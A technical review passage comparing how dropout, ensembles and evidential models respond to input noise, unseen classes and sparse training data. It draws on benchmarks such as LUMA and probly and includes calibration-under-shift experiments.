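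LUMA objects that Gaussian noise is unrealistic, so it adds background sounds to the recordings, typing and scanning errors to the texts, and 15 kinds of damage to the pictures, only one of which is Gaussian noise. It also has separate settings for each type of uncertainty. Damaged samples may raise both types, switched labels should raise aleatoric uncertainty, and less varied training data should raise epistemic uncertainty.

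They tested Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, and RCML, the 2024 evidential model that averages its views' evidence. RCML's epistemic score is the uncertainty mass u. For dropout and the ensemble, it is the entropy of a set of class probabilities meant to reflect only the model's own uncertainty. The table shows how the scores changed with damaged samples and how well the epistemic score separated held-out classes from known ones.

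| Model | Change in aleatoric score | Change in epistemic score | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, damaged | AUROC, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, image | +59% | +55% | 33.5% | 35.4% | 0.54 |
| Dropout, audio | +97% | +54% | 86.7% | 71.2% | 0.47 |
| Dropout, text | +94% | +2% | 96.5% | 82.1% | 0.53 |
| Dropout, all three | +122% | +12% | 99.1% | 92.8% | 0.50 |
| Ensemble, image | −7% | 0% | 38.7% | 40.6% | 0.54 |
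| Ensemble, audio | +156% | +50% | 91.2% | 76.3% | 0.49 |
| Ensemble, text | +81% | −1% | 97.3% | 84.8% | 0.54 |
| Ensemble, all three | +115% | +21% | 99.6% | 95.4% | 0.50 |
| RCML, all three | +65% | +106% | 97.3% | 82.5% | 0.91 |

Both scores of the multimodal dropout model rose with noise, but its epistemic score did not distinguish held-out classes from known ones at all. The audio dropout model is a clearer example, because its epistemic score rose by more than half with noise but was slightly worse than chance at detecting words that were not in its training data.

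Excluding RCML, the three models whose epistemic score rose by 50 percent or more had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.54, while the three whose score changed by less than 3 percent had AUROCs of 0.53 or 0.54. RCML had both the largest rise and by far the highest AUROC, but one model isn't enough to show that the two are related.

### Whether the LUMA models had trained on noise

How to interpret these changes depends on whether the models had already seen noise in training. The paper doesn't state this outright, but they probably had. Bezirganyan and colleagues generated a separate noisy version of the dataset, with noise in every sample, and they describe models as "trained on" the version with less varied data. The image models also became slightly more accurate with noise, whereas a network trained on clean pictures would normally lose accuracy on pictures damaged at the fourth of five intensities,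 the level used here.

If so, each row compares a model trained on clean data with one trained on noisy data, whereas the usual noise test gives clean and noisy inputs to the same model. Noise that a model has trained on should raise its aleatoric uncertainty but leave its epistemic uncertainty nearly unchanged. The multimodal dropout model roughly fit this pattern but still failed on the held-out classes. RCML detected them, but its epistemic score doubled for noise it had trained on.

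If the noise was new to the models, RCML did well on both the noise test and new classes, while the audio dropout model passed the noise test but failed on new classes. Whether or not the noise was new, dropout's response to noise is a poor guide to its response to new classes.

The image ensemble's accuracy rose by two percentage points, so the slight fall in its aleatoric score was in the right direction. The rise in RCML's uncertainty was much too large. Its average u went from 0.43 to about 0.89, although it still classified 82.5 percent of the samples correctly.

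RCML was also the only method whose two scores rose consistently as the researchers switched more labels, which they count in its favour. But switching labels was meant to raise aleatoric uncertainty, and u rose by 58 percent when 30 percent of labels were switched, so u seems to mix the two kinds of uncertainty. The experiment is hard to interpret because the accuracy of all three multimodal models fell below 15 percent, a much larger drop than 30 percent of wrong labels would explain.

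### Unseen classes in other comparisons

*Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-view Data*, by Jung and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the models certainly trained on damaged inputs. The researchers made three views of each CIFAR-10 picture by damaging it in three ways, at intensities 1, 3 and 5. They used the first three kinds of damage in a standard collection, whose usual order begins with three forms of pixel noise, Gaussian first. They trained six methods on these views and tested whether uncertainty separated these pictures from SVHN house numbers and from CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training data.

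| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-view Gaussian process (MGP) | 73.3% | 1.8% | 0.803 | 0.748 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 74.8% | 1.3% | 0.788 | 0.725 |
| Ensemble on joined views | 73.0% | 15.4% | 0.769 | 0.721 |
| SNGP | 61.5% | 2.0% | 0.753 | 0.705 |
| Late-fusion ensemble | 75.4% | 9.5% | 0.722 | 0.693 |
| Evidential model (TMC) | 72.4% | 10.8% | 0.681 | 0.675 |

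The density curves of TMC, the 2021 model by Han and colleagues, helped establish the multi-view noise test. Here TMC came last at detecting unknown pictures, on both sets. Its accuracy was within one percentage point of MGP's, so weaker classification can't explain most of the gap in detection between them. SNGP, a single network with a Gaussian-process output layer, was much less accurate than TMC but better at detecting unknown pictures.

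The same six methods were also tested with Gaussian noise on half of the views. The late-fusion ensemble had the second-highest accuracy in that experiment on five of six datasets, yet it came fifth of six at detecting unknown pictures. SNGP had the lowest accuracy on five of the six datasets and came fourth at detection. The comparison is loose, because the two experiments used different data and the noise experiment measured only accuracy, but it gives no sign that a method which stays accurate under Gaussian noise will also recognise unknown classes.

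MGP may owe part of its lead to a difference in noise between the training data and the SVHN and CIFAR-100 pictures. Jung and colleagues describe no damage to those pictures. If the pictures were clean, they differed from the training data in their lack of noise as well as their content, and a model that measures distance would react to either difference.

In November 2026, Hofman, Damke and colleagues published a much larger comparison in *probly*, a software package with a benchmark. They tested 23 methods and an ordinary network on ImageNet, and a slightly longer list on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, the "far" unknowns were textures and photographs of plants and animals, and the "near" unknowns were objects that resemble the known classes more closely. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three runs.

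| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |

Hofman and colleagues call the evidential models "among the worst performers". That fits the ImageNet results, where only five methods did worse than evidential deep learning on the far unknowns. On CIFAR-10, evidential deep learning ranked in the middle, with 11 methods below it. Its results there varied so much between runs that the difference between it and the ordinary network on far unknowns may be due to chance.

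The posterior network's design should make it good at the noise test. It estimates how densely the training data of each class cover the region around an input, and it assigns almost no evidence to an input far from all of them. On ImageNet, however, it detected new classes only slightly better than chance. The model measures density in a learned 16-dimensional space, where photographs of unknown objects may end up among those of known ones. Noise that moved an input out of the covered region would raise the model's uncertainty without revealing this problem.

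Artificial data allows a stricter check because the researchers know the true probabilities. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) generated points with two features and two classes. Only a point's distance from the centre carries information about its class. In their first dataset, this distance averages 10 for one class and 18 for the other. They compared four deep-learning methods (an ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss, dropout and evidential deep learning) with a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture, a statistical model that estimates how each class's data are distributed.

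All six methods were fairly well calibrated where training data were plentiful. The researchers also tested points at distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000. There, the deep methods, which used ReLU networks, mostly gave one class a probability close to 1 and reported almost no uncertainty, while the Gaussian process stayed close to 50 percent and reported high uncertainty. A point at distance 100 is about seven times as far out as the average training point. Adding noise of σ = 7 to normalised features lengthens them by roughly the same factor, so these deep methods would also have done badly in a noise test with strong noise, as the theorem about ReLU networks predicts.

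Their confidence may have been justified. Nearly all points at such distances come from the class with the wider spread, so someone who knew the two distributions would also be nearly certain. On the second dataset, the networks' probabilities in the sparse outer region almost matched the true ones. But the networks had no training points further out to show that the pattern continued, and their uncertainty didn't reflect this lack of data.

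Grefsrud and colleagues tried many network sizes and training settings. Those that gave less extreme predictions far from the data mostly produced networks that had learned badly. Replacing ReLU with tanh, whose output is bounded, sometimes raised the uncertainty of the two ensembles and the evidential model without reducing accuracy, but not consistently across datasets or amounts of training data.

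Even the Gaussian process failed on one dataset, which had two identical classes. It correctly gave each class a probability of about 50 percent, but as the training data grew, its learned output variance shrank towards zero and its uncertainty vanished everywhere. Its usual response to distant inputs therefore depends on what it learns from the data as well as its formula. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from three simple datasets and a few methods.

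### Why the evidential results disagree

RCML's AUROC of 0.91 on LUMA is hard to reconcile with TMC's 0.68 and with the low ranking of evidential models on ImageNet. Part of the difference probably comes from the data. RCML classified 97 percent of the clean LUMA samples correctly, and a recording of an unfamiliar word or a text about an unfamiliar subject may be easy to tell from the known ones. In the experiment by Jung and colleagues, all three views were damaged copies of one small picture, and TMC misclassified more than a quarter of the known pictures. High uncertainty was therefore justified for many known pictures, which makes unknown ones harder to pick out.

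The models also differ. RCML uses averaging, while TMC uses Dempster's rule, which gives a lower u for the same evidence. The evidential model in *probly* has one view and produces its evidence with an exponential function. No experiment has changed these choices one at a time on the same unknown classes.

In LUMA, the comparison methods, dropout and ensembles, did no better than chance, but in *probly* they reached 0.78 and 0.82 on the far unknowns for ImageNet and about 0.9 on those for CIFAR-10. Something in the LUMA experiment may have lowered their results, perhaps the way it calculates their epistemic scores. RCML's large lead over them is therefore weak evidence that evidential learning is better, although their poor results can't explain RCML's own score of 0.91. LUMA reports held-out detection only for the epistemic scores. The entropy of an ordinary softmax classifier might have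 done just as well on the same samples.

The results suggest that evidential models can detect new classes on some data but can't be relied on to do so. The *probly* results are stronger evidence on this point than LUMA's because they include an ordinary network for comparison, repeated runs and several sets of unknown classes. They are also consistent with the theoretical doubts about what evidential uncertainty measures. Hofman and colleagues caution, based on their experiments on collecting training data, that the ranking of methods may change considerably from one dataset to another.

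### Sparse training data

A classifier should also be uncertain when it was trained on too few examples of a class, or on examples that were too similar to each other. The Gaussian-noise test can't check this, because it changes the test input, not the training data.

LUMA can make its training data less varied without changing the number of samples. It selects each sample with a probability proportional to 1/Dᵏ, where D is the distance between the sample's features and the average for its class. With k = 0, every sample is equally likely to be selected. The experiment used k = 20, so a sample 10 percent further from the average than another was only 15 percent as likely to be selected. Models therefore learned mostly from typical examples, which should make them more uncertain about unusual ones.

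The epistemic score fell in seven of the eight dropout and ensemble models, though usually by only a few percent. RCML's score rose by 16 percent, and its accuracy fell from 97.3 to 84.5 percent. Bezirganyan and colleagues suggest that dropout and ensembles may fail to detect inputs outside their training data. But the image models became about 6 percentage points more accurate with less varied data, so the test pictures may have become more typical too, in which case lower uncertainty would have been correct.

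Grefsrud and colleagues varied the amount of training data from 250 points to 10,000. As the data grew, the average uncertainty on ordinary test points fell or stayed about the same for five methods. It increased for the evidential model, whose uncertainty values they found hard to interpret.

If epistemic uncertainty is high where a model lacks data, it should help researchers decide which new samples to label. Hofman and colleagues tested this by starting with a small labelled set and repeatedly labelling the samples with the highest uncertainty. On two tabular datasets, most methods did no better than an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen samples. Choosing samples by total uncertainty consistently worked better than choosing them by epistemic uncertainty alone.

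On CIFAR-10, ensembles learned faster than the ordinary network, but mainly because they were better classifiers. Even when trained on randomly chosen samples, they matched an ordinary network trained on samples selected by its uncertainty. A score could therefore rise reliably with noise and still be of little help in finding gaps in a training set.

### Models that learn to estimate the noise

Some recent models receive artificial noise in training so that they can recognise it later. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion*, took this furthest. Their fusion method, UDML, learns to predict how much noise the researchers added. It works as follows:

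1. The model first trains on clean data for half of the training time.
2. In the second half, the researchers add Gaussian noise of a known level σ to a view.
3. The view's network turns the noisy input into a mean, meant to describe its content, and a variance v, meant to describe its noise.
4. A small extra network E receives only v and learns to predict σ by minimising (E(v) − σ)².
5. At test time, the square of the predicted noise level serves as the view's uncertainty, and a higher uncertainty gives the view less weight.

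The model also corrects for how strongly it depends on each view, which it measures by removing one view at a time and recording how much the output changes. On CREMA-D, a set of clips of actors expressing emotions, it depended four times as much on the sound as on the picture, so the correction gives the picture more weight than its noise level alone would.

Wei and colleagues found that an older uncertainty measure hardly responded to noise below σ = 4 in CREMA-D images, and still gave the images considerable weight above σ = 10. With their own method, the weight based on noise alone falls smoothly towards zero as σ grows. This is an improvement for weighting views. But the extra network was trained to predict σ, so as a noise test, the result shows little more than that the network learned its task.

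For such a model, noise is no longer unfamiliar, so only aleatoric uncertainty should rise. The predicted noise level doesn't measure that uncertainty, because an input can be obviously noisy while its class is still easy to recognise.

The estimator is also limited in detecting unknown classes. A sharp photograph of an eleventh bird species contains no added noise, so a perfect noise estimator would return zero for it. Making the estimator more accurate should therefore make it react less to a new species.

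Wei and colleagues also note that samples from a class with little training data may receive high uncertainty even when their views are clean, and the model may then give those views too little weight. They leave separating noise from scarce data to future work.

The best evidence for the method is a test on a type of noise it was not trained on. Wei and colleagues applied salt noise, which turns scattered pixels white, as well as Gaussian noise. The table compares UDML's accuracy on CREMA-D with that of LDDU, the strongest earlier method in their comparison.

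| Noise (strength) | LDDU | UDML | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 70.0% | 1.5 |
| Gaussian (5) | 60.3% | 67.5% | 7.2 |
| Gaussian (10) | 56.1% | 63.0% | 6.8 |
| Salt (5) | 61.3% | 68.3% | 7.1 |
| Salt (10) | 57.1% | 64.5% | 7.4 |

UDML's advantage was as large with salt noise as with Gaussian noise, so its robustness extends beyond the type of noise it was trained on. But the table gives only accuracy, and a model can classify images with salt noise well even if its uncertainty estimates are wrong.

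The noise estimator also accounts for only part of the advantage. When Wei and colleagues removed it, accuracy with Gaussian noise of strength 5 fell from 67.5 to 64.6 percent, still more than 4 points above LDDU. They ran this comparison only with Gaussian noise, so the estimator's contribution with salt noise is unknown.

Salt noise is also fairly similar to Gaussian noise, because both add random variation to individual pixels, whereas fog and blur remove fine detail. An estimator that has learned to detect grain might even treat a blurred picture as unusually clean, and the salt-noise test can't rule this out.

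### Calibration with one kind of damage

Noise can also enter after training, when researchers adjust a model's confidence. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, did this with an extension of temperature scaling, which on its own corrects too little when images are badly damaged. They took 5,000 labelled images, pixelated them at five intensities, and kept the clean versions as a sixth set. Their simpler method fits one temperature to all six sets together. The other fits a temperature to each set and then chooses among them:

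chosen set = the j that minimises |μ_test − μⱼ|

Here μ is the average of the model's highest class probability over a set of images. The method needs no labels for the new images, and about 100 of them were enough to estimate μ_test. In one example, the new images had a mild elastic distortion, and the set closest to them in average confidence had pixelation of intensity 3. Using that set's temperature also gave the lowest calibration error.

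Salvador and colleagues tested the methods on kinds of damage other than pixelation. They also excluded changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, because the networks had seen those in training. On the remaining kinds, both methods had a lower average calibration error than the alternatives at every intensity. They then repeated the experiment with other kinds of damage in place of pixelation, always leaving the chosen kind out of the test, and the choice made little difference overall. This is fairly good evidence that one kind of synthetic damage can stand in for others, at least for setting the general level of a model's confidence.

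They then tested changes that were not made by a damage filter. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected to resemble the original ones, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings of the same classes. In Office-Home, the images change between artworks, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs, and in VisDA they change from computer-generated pictures to real ones. The table gives ECE in percent. The last two rows are averages over 12 changes of style and six models.

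| Test data | No correction | Ordinary temperature scaling | One temperature for all six sets | Temperature of the closest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (closest match) | 8.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.3 | 16.1 | 15.9 | 10.7 |
| Office-Home | 14.0 | 13.9 | 12.5 | 14.3 |
| VisDA | 22.8 | 23.0 | 14.1 | 17.2 |

Both methods helped in most cases, but less reliably than with synthetic damage. Choosing the closest set cut the error on sketches by more than half, but on Office-Home it was slightly worse than no correction. The method assumes that two sets of images with the same average confidence need the same correction. That may hold when pixelation and distortion lower confidence and accuracy together, but artworks and clip art can affect the two differently.

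The assumption fails completely for unknown classes. If a model had the same average confidence on pictures of bicycles as on moderately pixelated pictures of birds, the method would apply the same temperature to both, even though the model had classified many of the birds correctly and none of the bicycles.

These experiments suggest that a convincing test of a noise-trained model would keep at least one family of damage out of everything that shapes the model, including the random changes made to training images and the data used to choose its settings. Researchers should leave out each family in turn, as Salvador and colleagues did, and use families that differ more than salt and Gaussian noise do. They should compare uncertainty with errors on the left-out damage, both for this model and for a copy trained without noise. They should also include clean samples of unseen classes, since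 the model can't identify those by detecting noise.
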